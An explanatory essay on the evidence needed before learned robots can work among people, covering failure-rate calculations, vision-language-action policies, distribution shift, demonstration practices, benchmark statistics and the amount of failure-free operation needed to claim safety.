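# Why moving from robot demonstrations to full-scale deployment is hard: adaptive systems, high-dimensional inputs and test coverage

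## What must be shown before a robot may work among people?

Robots have worked in car plants since 1961, mostly behind fences. Developers now want them to work among people, with driverless cars on public streets, wheeled arms and humanoids (robots with a roughly human shape) in warehouses, and eventually several kinds of robots in homes. Many of these machines do well in demonstrations, where the developers choose or prepare the conditions. Deployment is routine operation at customers' sites or in public, where the developers do not control the conditions. It can come years after a demonstration, and much of the delay concerns the evidence a maker must show before the robot may run without a person beside it to supervise.

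### The fenced cell

The evidence is easy to get for the older kind of robot. In a typical cell, a technician programs an arm to weld, paint or load parts, and the arm repeats that program on parts of known shape in known places. A fence keeps people out, and an interlock stops the arm when someone opens the gate. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, notes in its technical manual that such a robot moves predictably as long as the workpiece and the environment stay constant. Even then, a complex program may include movements so rare that they surprise people nearby.

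A fence keeps people out of the robot's reach, so most unexpected movements can damage only a part or a tool. Engineers then need to show only that the arm stops when someone opens the gate or hits the emergency button, which they can do by calculation. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) work through this calculation for a standard Siemens emergency-stop circuit in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. An emergency-stop button detects the demand to stop, a safety controller evaluates it, and two contactors (heavy-duty switches, one backing up the other) cut the power.

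Each stage has a failure rate, the expected number of failures of a stated kind per hour, mile or task. For mechanical parts the engineer derives it from how many cycles the part lasts, what fraction of its failures are dangerous, and how many of those the circuit's self-checks catch (at least 99% here). Electronic parts come with a rate from the manufacturer. The engineer also checks that a single cause is unlikely to disable both channels at once. Then the three stages add up:

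9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ + 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ + 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour

That is about one in 136 million hours. Engineers can calculate this rate without running a circuit for that long because the circuit has few parts, all with known wear and failure data, and because the arm is harmless once it stops.

It covers only the hardware, though, and people do go inside the fence. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths, 34 of them involving stationary robots. In 24 cases the record mentions maintenance, often an ordinary task such as clearing a jam or cleaning a sensor. For traditional robots, Layne recommends enforcing the guarding and shutting down and locking out the power before non-routine work. A later count, *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024), lists 77 severe accidents between 2015 and 2022, 54 with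 stationary robots and 23 with mobile ones. These counts cannot show which kind is more dangerous without the hours people spent near each. Layne's cases do suggest that a fenced cell fails to protect people mainly when guarding or lockout lapses.

### Taking the conditions away

Suppose the fence goes and everything else stays. *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* (2020) lists the usual substitutes. The robot can halt, with its power on, whenever a person is in the shared area. It can adjust its speed to the person's distance. Or its maker can limit its power and force, so that a collision does less damage. The first two replace a barrier with a measurement, and the measurement takes time. A standard formula for placing a sensor gives the minimum distance between the line where it detects a person and the moving machine:

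S = K × T + C

K is the person's approach speed (1.6 metres per second for someone walking), T is the time from detection to standstill, and C allows for how far a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it. Ding and colleagues put the worst-case T for a small humanoid, the Unitree G1, at about 1.1 seconds. A walking person covers roughly 1.8 metres in that time, and the robot may also be walking towards them.

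Legs add a further difficulty, because a walking humanoid falls when its power is cut, whereas a fixed arm comes to rest. Some models now weigh nearly 200 pounds, and a safety engineer interviewed by the Wall Street Journal, in a 2026 article republished by Mint, warned that a humanoid without power "can fall over and crush you". According to the same article, Agility's humanoids in an auto-parts factory work inside a Plexiglas cage. The safe state for such a robot is standing upright, which requires its balance software to keep working. Ding and colleagues interrupted the G1's communications twelve times, by four methods, and each time it came to a stable stand within 1.3 seconds. They still assign no failure rate to that response, because nobody has established one for the balance software.

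In the cell, an engineer could test the arm on every part it would ever handle. A street or a home is an open environment, where no one can list all the objects, people and events in advance. Without such a list, a tester cannot define what it would mean to have tested everything. *Software Engineering for Robotics* (Le Goues, Elbaum and colleagues, 2024), a report on a workshop of roboticists and software engineers, describes such surroundings as often difficult or impossible to model fully, let alone specify. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that learn, uses a cup as its running example. A camera image may show the cup's shape but not its weight or friction, and being able to recognise a new cup does not mean a robot can work out how to grip it.

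A programmer also cannot write a fixed routine for each unlisted object, so developers turn to learning. A policy is the learned function that turns a robot's sensor readings into actions. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write it as π(Aₜ | oₜ), where oₜ is what the robot has at time t (camera images, an instruction in words, and the state of its own joints) and Aₜ is a short run of movements to carry out next. A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that serves as a policy, and Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, ranks such models as the most capable policies for handling objects. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) describes the usual three-part design. An encoder converts images into units the network can process, a backbone already trained on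 images and text relates them to the instruction, and an action head produces the movements. Most recent models have 3 to 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

Training starts with an operator steering the robot by remote control through a task, such as folding a shirt, while a computer records it. In the common format that *LA4VLA* (2026) describes, each recording contains the images, the sequence of actions and an instruction naming the goal. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters until it can predict roughly what the operator did next from the images and the instruction. Kadam and Parsa report about 10,000 hours of robot data for π₀, a model from 2024, and about 20,000 for LingBot-VLA, from 2026. Researchers also call these recordings demonstrations, so the term "training demonstrations" helps distinguish them from public demonstrations.

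An engineer can trace a fixed program's movement to the instruction that caused it, but cannot do the same with a policy. A policy tends to work in situations close to those the operators recorded, and nobody can specify in advance how far from them it will keep working. Errors also compound, because a reach that lands slightly off puts the gripper where no operator ever put it, and the next prediction starts from there. Agia lists object shape, lighting and the phrasing of the instruction among the things that can disrupt current policies, and expects some of the resulting failures to be difficult or impossible to foresee. Some policies choose their actions partly at random, but even one that always gave the same output for the same input would hardly ever receive the same input twice. The Journal's article is therefore slightly inaccurate when it calls older robots "deterministic" and humanoids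 "probabilistic".

The remaining condition is that the robot has not changed since it was tested. An adaptive system's behaviour changes after testing, through learning, memory or software updates. Developers may retrain a policy on records from robots in service and send out the new version. A robot may also store what it has encountered and act on it later, which Gao and colleagues point out can happen without changing its parameters. Such changes can improve performance. Kadam and Parsa describe RECAP, a method that trains on the robot's own attempts and experts' corrections as well as on training demonstrations; it roughly halved the failure rate on the hardest of its tasks. But the attempts that the maker logged before an update show how the earlier version behaved, and the updated robot may behave differently.

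### Capability, reliability and safety

Publicity for robots tends to merge three claims. Capability means that the robot can do the task, which a genuine video of one success can establish. Reliability means that it keeps doing the task at a known rate under stated conditions. Showing this takes many trials (single attempts, each scored as success, failure or partial progress) and honest records. Gao and colleagues warn, for instance, that 90% success with retries is a different result from 90% at the first attempt, and any help from an operator must also be recorded.

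Safety means that the risk of harm stays within a stated limit. Gao and colleagues define a hazard as a condition that may cause harm, and risk as a combination of how likely the harm is and how severe. Task performance is a separate matter from safety. A home robot could put every cup in the right cupboard while swinging its elbow through the space where a child stands, or drop every towel it picks up and hurt nobody. The survey by Gao and colleagues cites Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which performance and safety violations are scored separately. Systems trained for performance alone scored highly but broke the safety limits.

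Reliability and safety were separate for a robot in a fenced cell, since a bad weld endangered no one in the room. They overlap when a robot works among people. A driverless car that hits a pedestrian it failed to detect has both failed at its task and caused harm, and so has a kitchen robot that drops a pan of hot oil. For such tasks, a maker cannot treat reliability as a purely commercial matter and argue for safety separately.

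### Terms for the evidence

A robot's operational design domain is the set of conditions (places, speeds, weather, tasks) for which its maker intends it. For a wheeled robot that moves plastic boxes from warehouse shelves to a packing table, the domain might be dry, lit indoor aisles, travel at walking pace, boxes of up to 15 kilograms, and only trained staff nearby. Meeting a visitor's child would be outside that domain, regardless of how the robot would respond.

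Test coverage is the share of relevant inputs, situations or program parts that a set of tests has exercised, by some stated measure. If a robot's maker picks ten box types, five shelf heights and four light levels, there are 200 combinations, and testing 150 of them gives 75% coverage. This measure doesn't include wet floors, so a buyer can't use the 75% to judge how the robot will perform on them.

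A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained or tested and those in which it is used. It can happen when a warehouse changes its lamps or someone knocks the robot's camera out of line. Even a small change can have a large effect. On one simulated benchmark that Gao and colleagues cite, altered camera viewpoints cut a model's success rate from 95.3% to 16.8%.

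A failure rate has to be defined for a specific kind of failure. Two dropped boxes in 10,000 lifts suggest a drop rate of 0.02% per lift. The number of collisions with staff per hour of operation is a separate rate, and a low value for one is not evidence that the other is low.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the warehouse robot, the main claim might be that it will not injure anyone working in the aisles. Narrower claims would support it, for example that the robot's scanner detects a leg at two metres and that the robot can stop within one metre, each with test results. Part of the support might come from a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks the robot's behaviour during operation and can limit, stop or replace its actions. The argument also needs a reason to believe that its list of hazards is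 complete, which is probably the hardest part to supply in an open environment.

Certification is a formal finding, by the maker or an independent body depending on the rules, that a product meets a stated standard or law. The warehouse robot might be certified for industrial use. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) notes that the 2025 edition of the main industrial-robot standard excludes consumer products for the home, so that certification would not cover the same arm in a home kitchen.

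### Three obstacles

All of this evidence is harder to produce for a learned robot in an open environment. The most basic difficulty is that any robot a maker would consider releasing will cause severe injuries so rarely that ordinary testing may never show one. The engineers of the emergency-stop circuit avoided long testing by adding up the known failure rates of its parts. That method doesn't work for a learned policy, because its parameters don't have failure rates that anyone can look up. The evidence has to come from running the robot for a very long time, or from an argument that can replace that testing.

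The variety of sensor input also makes testing difficult. One colour image of 640 by 480 pixels consists of 921,600 numbers, which makes it a high-dimensional input, and a robot may have several cameras. Nearly all possible combinations of those numbers are visual noise that no camera would ever record, but the rest still include every kitchen at every hour with every arrangement of clutter. Testers have no generally valid rule for deciding when two images are similar enough that passing a test on one counts as passing on the other.

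Both problems would be easier if the robot's software stayed the same while evidence accumulated. A single policy may use the same parameters for many tasks, so an update that stops the robot dropping cups can also change how it moves near a person, and the maker has to find out whether it did. If the maker freezes the software, the existing test results still apply, but the known faults remain. Frequent updates may well produce a better robot, but each version has less operating history.

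## What does a successful demonstration show?

The first evidence about a new robot is usually a demonstration, and outsiders rarely see any other kind. Viewers often take a video of one success as a sign that the robot is reliable as well as capable, but whether they should depends mostly on what happened off camera.

### Off camera

A demonstration video can leave out failed attempts. If a robot succeeds at one attempt in ten and its developers film 22 attempts, they have a 90% chance of recording at least one success, which will look the same on video as a success by a robot that never fails. Some videos do come with a success rate. Genesis AI, a robotics company, showed its robotic hands cracking an egg one-handed and slicing tomatoes, and Notebookcheck's *Amazing fine motor control* puts the success rate on the difficult tasks at only around 60 to 70%. Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*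 shows two humanoids tidying a bedroom and making the bed in under two minutes, but it gives no success rate, so viewers can't tell how many attempts the company filmed.

A person may also be controlling the robot remotely. Tesla's Optimus humanoids seemed to act on their own at an event in October 2024, but it later emerged that people were controlling them, according to eWeek's *1st World Humanoid Robot Games*. The organisers of Beijing's 2026 half-marathon for humanoids were open about remote control, and by their count only 38% of the entries ran autonomously (Scientific American, 2026). Neo, a robot sold for the home, does chores under remote control, according to DeGeurin's *Robots are finally folding towels* (2026). A remotely controlled demonstration gives good evidence about a robot's motors, joints and hands, but none about its policy.

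Developers can prepare the scene as well. The Beijing robots ran on a dedicated course they had rehearsed, with support crews. A clip of one of them, Lightning, spread widely online, though the same robot also crashed into a barricade and fell, and its handlers had to stand it up again. Preparation is harder to spot indoors. Someone watching a robot fold a shirt can't tell whether the shirt, the table and the lamp are the ones its operators used when recording the training demonstrations.

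Editing a demonstration video can remove a failed grasp, or the moment when someone pushes a dropped object back within reach, and faster playback hides how slowly the robot works.

### An outsider's list of chores

The roboticist Benjie Holson (2025) wrote rules against some of these tricks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*. He set robot makers fifteen household tasks in five groups (doors, laundry, tools, fingertip work and wet jobs), with a bronze, a silver and a gold medal in each, and filmed himself doing them. Each entry had to be an uncut, normal-speed video of a general-purpose robot working autonomously, and the robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson had. But the rules don't limit how many attempts came before the one on video, and entrants still arrange the scene themselves.

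Holson picked tasks that he thought were too hard for policies trained on recordings of operators, who typically repeated one 10-to-30-second activity hundreds of times. Operators mostly couldn't feel the forces at the robot's wrists or do much with its fingers beyond opening and closing them. The robots had no sense of touch, and he guessed from videos that they were precise to about 1–3 centimetres. Towels suit such a robot because it can pinch and lift them and check the result visually. Turning a key seemed to require more than this, and he estimated that robots were 3 to 10 years away from hanging up a dress shirt.

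Physical Intelligence, a company that trains vision-language-action models, worked through much of the list within about three months. The company's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes how its researchers fine-tuned their latest model, based on π0.6, by training it further on recordings of each task. Most tasks took less than nine hours of recordings, and turning a sock inside out took about eight. The robots went through a self-closing door, unlocked a lock, made a peanut butter sandwich and washed a greasy pan. The average success rate across the tasks was 52%, and the average task progress was 72%.

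Task progress gives partial credit. A robot that always completes the first nine steps of a ten-step task and always misses the last has 90% progress and a success rate of zero. The score helps researchers distinguish a policy that nearly works from one that does nothing. It is less useful to a customer, because the missed step may be essential for safety, such as turning off the hob.

The result is more informative than an ordinary company video because an outsider chose the tasks, so Physical Intelligence couldn't build a list around what its robots already did well. Some of its attempts departed from Holson's versions. Its gripper was too wide for a shirt sleeve, so the team did the silver laundry task instead of the gold one. The robot peeled the orange with a metal tool, which breaks the rules, and the company doesn't count that one. Holson wanted the keys dropped into the robot's waiting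 hand, but the robot picked its key up from a table. Some of the robots were arms fixed in place. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, an interview with Holson, credits the company with 11 of the 15 tasks. That total matches the company's own list only if the orange is included.

On average, the robots failed at almost half their attempts, which viewers could not tell from the videos. The company acknowledges that the policies are often inconsistent and that it could have done more to raise the success rate. Its text does not give the number of trials behind either average.

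The company also ran a comparison that is better evidence about its method than the medals are. It fine-tuned a standard vision-language model, which had learned from images and text but had no training on robot data before that. That model completed none of the tasks and averaged 9% progress. A few hours of recordings were therefore enough only because the company's own model had already learned from a large and varied set of robot data. Adding a chore to such a robot now takes little new data, which is a real change in what robots can do. The comparison does not show whether the robot could do the same chore in somebody else's kitchen.

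Holson was surprised by the speed. He had assumed that spreading peanut butter required force sensors, but Physical Intelligence did it with cameras alone. A camera on the wrist shows the knife bending and the bread giving way, and the policy can infer the force from that. Holson told Scientific American that he used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now thinks they are at least six years away. But he named reliability and safety as the biggest remaining bottleneck, and said the robot might not work with a different table, different lighting and a different sock.

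### The harder list

Holson's *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, Part II, adds fifteen tasks, including catching a thrown egg, separating a yolk, hammering in a nail, putting on a duvet cover, and getting into a car and fastening the seat belt. Commenters had complained that the cleaning robots in the first round waved a sponge around without cleaning much, so one new task requires the robot to wipe up a large ketchup spill without leaving residue. Holson still bans cuts, but he dropped the rule about normal speed because he concluded that he could not get robot companies to follow it.

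Nobody appears to have claimed a medal from the second list by early December 2026, though some robots have come close to completing individual tasks. The two Figure humanoids spread a comforter over a bed, but Holson's version also requires a top sheet, a bottom sheet and decorative pillows. Genesis AI's hands can crack an egg, which is only the first step in cooking one. Nature's *'Robot Olympics' reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026) describes robots that broke sprint records but struggled to hammer nails.

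When Holson published the second list, four items from the first were still unclaimed: a self-closing push door, the dress shirt, the orange peeled without a tool, and a stricter version of the key task in which the robot uses only one hand. A Chinese company, Xingdong Era, has since announced that its robot peeled an orange by hand and beat Physical Intelligence's times for unlocking and for turning a sock, according to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026). The announcement's figures cover speed and the amount of training data, but a faster robot may still fail more often.

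### How much twenty trials can show

A success rate is more informative than a video, but only if it rests on enough trials. Suppose a robot succeeds in 20 trials out of 20. If its true success rate is p, the chance of that perfect score is p multiplied by itself 20 times. The usual 95% confidence interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its lower limit is the value of p at which a perfect score would happen only 2.5% of the time:

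p²⁰ = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/20) ≈ 0.832

A robot that succeeds in all 20 trials could have a true success rate as low as 83.2%. At that rate, it would fail about one attempt in six, yet one in every 40 sets of 20 trials would have no failures.

The uncertainty is wider when some trials fail. For n trials, the margin on either side of the measured rate is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

and it is widest when p is one half. Getting it down to 10 percentage points takes 96 trials, or about 100 in round numbers. Each halving of the margin takes four times as many trials.

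| Trials | Margin if about half succeed | Lower limit if all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±22 points | 83.2% |
| 50 | ±14 points | 92.9% |
| 100 | ±10 points | 96.4% |
| 200 | ±7 points | 98.2% |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | 99.6% |

Comparing two robots is even harder. If one robot succeeds in 18 of 20 trials and another in 15 of 20, they fail seven times in total. If those seven failures were distributed at random among the 40 trials, a split at least as uneven as five to two would occur about 41% of the time. The first robot may well be better, but these trials provide very little evidence that it is.

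The formulas also assume that the trials are independent and that they sample the conditions of interest. Twenty attempts to lift the same mug from the same table in one afternoon give a fair estimate for that mug, on that table, in that light. A thousand more attempts would make the estimate very precise, but it would still not apply to a wine glass.

Published papers often omit the number of trials behind a success rate, so readers can't work out how uncertain it is. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 methods for controlling multi-fingered robot hands and found that only 70 of the papers stated how many trials they ran. Ninety-eight stated what counted as success, but no two used the same criterion. For a grasp, one required the robot to hold an object 10 centimetres above the table for 20 seconds, while another accepted half a second in simulation. In one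 study, researchers measured the error when the robot's own controller registered the task as finished. Two papers can therefore both report 90% success on what looks like the same task but have measured quite different things.

### Twenty steps in a row

Most of these figures describe short tasks, and household work is long. Fung (2026), in *Humanoid robots can sprint and box*, breaks laundry down into carrying the basket, sorting the clothes for different programmes, unloading the machine, hanging things up to dry, folding and ironing. He writes that no robot can yet do the whole process reliably. If a chore has 20 steps, each step works 95% of the time, and one failure ruins the result, then the robot completes the chore in

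0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

or 36% of attempts. To complete it 90% of the time, the robot would need each step to work about 99.5% of the time. A similar loss appears when a task needs two hands. Abuelsamen cites a system called ManipTrans, whose success rate fell by about a third when both hands had to succeed rather than one.

This calculation is too pessimistic for a robot that can correct itself. If the robot notices every failed step and can retry it once with the same odds, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the whole chore about 95% of the time. Figure describes its two-minute bedroom video as thousands of correct decisions in a row. Such a run would be nearly impossible if every slightly wrong movement were final, so the policy must be correcting many small errors. Failures also tend to cluster in the same runs, as when a dim room spoils several steps. For the same average success rate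 per step, this leaves more runs with no failures and raises the overall rate above 36%.

However, a robot can retry a step only if it notices the failure. Gao and colleagues point out that a closed gripper does not confirm a secure grasp, and that a robot which has made all the right washing movements still needs separate evidence that the cup is clean. Some steps also allow no second attempt. A robot can pick up a dropped towel, but it can't repair a dropped egg, and a dropped knife may injure someone nearby.

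### Toyota's blind trials

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) tests whether a policy benefits from training on many tasks before it specialises in one. The team, from the Toyota Research Institute, calls a policy with this broad initial training, or pretraining, a large behaviour model. They pretrained theirs on about 1,700 hours of recordings, including more than 500 tasks that the institute had recorded itself. They then fine-tuned it on individual tasks and compared it with policies trained from scratch on a single task.

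For each starting arrangement of objects, an evaluator ran every policy once, in random order and without knowing which policy was running, so gradual changes such as fading afternoon light affected all the policies about equally. Between runs, the evaluator put the objects back by matching the live camera view to an overlaid reference image. Each real task got 50 trials per policy and set of conditions, for 1,800 in total, and simulated tasks generally got 200 per policy and set of conditions.

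Evaluators filled in a checklist of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. Other people then checked about 27% of a larger pool of nearly 2,700 trials, which included some from earlier rounds, and disagreed about success in 2.31% of those they checked. That makes little difference when success rates are near 50%, but it would make a rate of 99% hard to confirm, because the scoring mistakes would outnumber the failures.

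When results were pooled across tasks, the fine-tuned model beat the single-task policies on real robots and in simulation, under normal conditions and under deliberate distribution shift. In simulation, it matched the single-task policies with under 30% of the task recordings. On the real-robot task of setting a breakfast table, it used 15% of the recordings and beat a single-task policy trained on all of them.

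The advantage was less consistent across individual tasks. On 16 simulated tasks that had been part of the pretraining, the fine-tuned model was clearly better on 3 under normal conditions and on 10 under distribution shift. Pretraining therefore helped most when conditions changed, though success rates still dropped on most tasks. The five harder real-world tasks, which included coring an apple and fitting a bicycle's brake rotor, were new to the model, and it had a clearly higher success rate on two of them. With 50 trials per policy, a real difference of less than about 20 percentage points can easily go undetected, so the other three comparisons are not evidence that the policies were equal.

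The fine-tuned model did unexpectedly badly at one simple task, turning a cup upside down in simulation. It succeeded only 33.5% of the time, far below both the single-task policy and the same model before fine-tuning. In 89 of 200 trials, the robot never left its starting position. This freezing didn't occur under distribution shift, where one would expect more trouble. A demonstration of the model's other skills would not have revealed this failure.

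The TRI LBM Team also caution against reading their success rates as absolute measures of performance. They deliberately made the tasks hard, aiming for success rates of about 50%, because differences between policies are easiest to see at that level. Easier starting positions would have raised every figure, and the same must be true of Physical Intelligence's 52%. Each result also comes from a single trained policy, and the confidence intervals don't include random variation in training, so a second policy trained the same way on the same data could score differently.

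### Moving the camera

Other researchers have measured how quickly a good score falls when they change the scene. Many start from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which an arm moves bowls, bottles and similar objects. Developers usually train a policy on LIBERO's recordings and test it in nearly the same scenes, and leading models succeed more than 90% of the time.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models, including versions of OpenVLA and π0, which were prominent at the time. They varied seven things: the layout of the objects, the camera's viewpoint, the robot's starting posture, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background textures and the noise in the images. Changes to the camera's viewpoint and the robot's starting posture reduced success the most, and modest changes could cut the success rate from about 95% to below 30%. Rewording the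 instruction made little difference because, as the researchers found on further investigation, the models tended to ignore the instruction altogether.

A model can ignore the instruction and still do well on the standard test, because the scene often reveals the task. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou et al., 2025) reports models that scored above 90% on the standard tasks but fell to zero under altered conditions. The models still made the grasping movement when the target was replaced with an unrelated object, and their actions did not change when the instructions were garbled. Both results suggest that a good part of the original score came from repeating memorised movements in familiar scenes. This would be dangerous in a home, where a robot told to pick up a mug might reach for whatever now stood in its place.

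More recent work shows the same tendency on harder tasks. Abuelsamen describes Bench2Dex, a simulated benchmark with 26 long two-handed tasks. The leading policy succeeded in about half of its trials under normal conditions, but in only a fifth when several conditions changed at once. The competing policies' scores were also so close after these changes that their original ranking no longer held. The policy that scores highest under normal conditions may therefore not be the best choice for a messy workplace.

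A defender of learned policies can object that simulators exaggerate this fragility. The images are artificial, and a policy fine-tuned on LIBERO's narrow set of recordings has been given little reason to cope with a moved camera. Simulators do add distortions of their own. The Toyota team had two tasks on which every policy did better on the real robot than in simulation. In one case the likely reason was a time limit that ended slow attempts before they could succeed. Abuelsamen also cites a set of computer-generated two-handed grasps that succeeded 54% of the time in one simulator and half as often in another, which used a lower friction setting. But errors like these can flatter a policy as easily as they can hurt it, so they justify less confidence in the exact percentages without showing that real robots are sturdier. (Combining simulated with real trials can correct for some of this.)

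### Homes and workplaces

The better reply is that the fragile models were trained on too little data. Toyota's results support this, since pretraining on varied tasks gave the largest advantage under distribution shift. RECAP's gains suggest that training on the robot's own attempts helps too. If the models need more variety and practice, companies can keep adding both, and the figures from 2025 will soon be out of date.

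A fair test of that argument is whether a robot can work in homes it has never entered. In *π0.5* (2025), Physical Intelligence reported tests of an earlier model in kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data, where a mobile robot cleared away dishes and tidied up. The model performed better as the researchers added more places to the training data. With about 100 places, it did nearly as well as a model trained in the test rooms themselves. A maker may therefore not need to record data in each customer's home for such chores. But matching a model trained in the test rooms does not make the robot dependable, because even a model trained in the room where it works can fail often.

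Results from paying customers are in some ways more impressive. In *The Physical Intelligence Layer* (Physical Intelligence, 2026), two partner companies describe using Physical Intelligence's models. Ultra, which packs online orders in warehouses, published a continuous video of a full shift in which its robot ran at 96.4% autonomy. Weave folds customers' clothes at a laundromat in San Francisco, where the garments vary in size, fabric and shape. Because the orders and laundry were real, the partners had much less control over the scene than a developer has in a laboratory.

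The autonomy figure doesn't measure success. On the same page, Weave defines autonomy as a share of total time. If Ultra means the same, an eight-hour shift at 96.4% would include about 17 minutes of human control, and the remaining time could still include mistakes that nobody corrected. Both companies keep people on call to take over remotely. This works well for Ultra's customers, since a person can fix a badly packed parcel before it leaves. But the figure is evidence for a robot with a remote supervisor. A maker who wants to remove the supervisor would need to show what happens in those 17 minutes without one.

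Weave's data was initially used only for fine-tuning. When Physical Intelligence also included it in the model's general training, missed grasps fell by 42% and interventions by 50%. So the robot improved partly because its training came to resemble its job more closely. This approach makes sense for a laundry, but it reduces the distribution shift without showing how the robot would handle unfamiliar conditions, such as a customer's home with a cat on the clean clothes. Holson estimates that each step towards wider use takes about ten times as much data, which turns days of recording into weeks or months.

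The best figure for a single job comes from an industrial laundry. DeGeurin reports that a company ran a robot there for an 18-hour shift, and it folded towels with 99.5% success at 68% of a human worker's pace. That success rate is far higher than the 52% of a year earlier, but the earlier figure covers a range of unfamiliar chores with a few hours of training for each, while the laundry figure covers one kind of object in one workplace over one shift. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* notes that doing a task hundreds of times a day for years is much harder than doing it once, and harder still in a dusty factory or a greasy kitchen. Holson makes the same point with driverless cars. Waymo's were on public roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride in one until 2024.

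Whether a 99.5% success rate is good enough depends on what happens in the other 0.5% of cases. A laundry can easily refold one towel in every 200. A kitchen robot that dropped one pan of hot oil in every 200 would be unusable. Its maker would have to demonstrate a failure rate thousands of times lower, and an 18-hour shift is far too short to do that.

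## How much failure-free operation would prove a robot safe?

Suppose the towel-folding robot hurt nobody during its 18-hour shift. By the standard statistical method, that record supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that the robot causes fewer than one injury every six hours. That assurance is too weak for any laundry to accept. The same method can be used to calculate how many injury-free hours a stronger claim would need.

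### Three divided by the rate

Let p be the chance of a dangerous failure in one unit of operation, which can be an hour, a mile or a task. The robot gets through one unit safely with probability 1 − p. If p never changes and each unit is independent of the others, the robot gets through n units in a row with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

As with the 20 perfect trials, the tester asks how easily a worse robot could have had the same luck. Here the whole 5% chance of error goes to one side, because only a failure rate that is too high matters:

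(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for a small p the logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p. This leaves

n ≈ 3/p

A robot whose failure rate is above p would have an even smaller chance of passing. So 3/p units of operation without a failure support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below p. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives 4.6/p for 99% confidence.

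"95% confidence" means that a robot with a failure rate at or above the limit would pass the test at most one time in 20. It does not mean that the robot has a 95% probability of being safe, because that probability also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test.

### 275 million miles

The best-known use of the rule is in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report on driverless cars (Kalra and Paddock, 2016). It starts from the 2013 death rate on US roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles (32,719 deaths). Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's fleet, the forerunner of Waymo's, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously.

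It takes much less driving to test safety against more frequent events. Americans reported 77 injuries and 190 crashes per 100 million miles, so if nothing went wrong, the same fleet could show in two months that it matched the injury rate and in one month that it matched the crash rate. A developer can therefore learn a good deal about ordinary crashes long before it has evidence about deaths.

The 275 million miles would show only that the cars are no deadlier than human drivers. A test with an 80% chance of detecting that they were safer would take about 11 billion miles if they were 20% safer, and 215 billion if they were 5% safer. The human death rate has also changed, falling from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot prove safety by test-driving alone.

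They also found that measuring a fatality rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the 100 cars. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, calls the 400 years silly. With 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, the measurement would take 14 years. By the same arithmetic, that fleet would cover 275 million miles in about five months.

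Jones is right that the number of years needed depends on the size of the fleet, but putting 100,000 cars on public roads would already be deployment. Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer could show before deployment. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) accepts that it may be impossible to measure the cars' safety accurately until very many are in use. It also argues against waiting, because the cars might improve faster on the road and save more lives overall.

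### Ten thousand household robots

A maker of household robots would face the same problem. Suppose it has 10,000 robots in homes, each working four hours a day, and wants to claim fewer than one dangerous failure in ten million hours. The rule requires

3 / 10⁻⁷ = 30 million hours

and the fleet works 40,000 hours a day, so the maker needs 750 days without a single dangerous failure. A pilot with 100 robots would need 205 years.

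A target of one dangerous failure per ten million hours is reasonable. A million home robots, each running four hours a day, would still have about 146 such failures a year.

The test would quickly expose a very dangerous robot. At one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, the fleet would have one every two and a half days. But good robots would often fail the test too. A robot with half the permitted failure rate has only a 22% chance of getting through the 750 days without a dangerous failure, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate has a 74% chance. To have a good chance of passing, a robot must therefore be far safer than its maker wants to claim.

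If one dangerous failure occurs, the requirement rises from 3/p to about 4.7/p, or 1,186 days in total. The maker would also want to fix the cause, and Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) warn in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that such a redesign could make the earlier data obsolete.

Confirming the emergency-stop circuit's calculated failure rate this way would take about 408 million hours of operation, or 28 years with 10,000 circuits each running four hours a day.

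### Two arguments from 1993

Aerospace engineers faced this difficulty before household robots were sold. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. It would fail about once in 10¹⁰ hours, so one copy would have to run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

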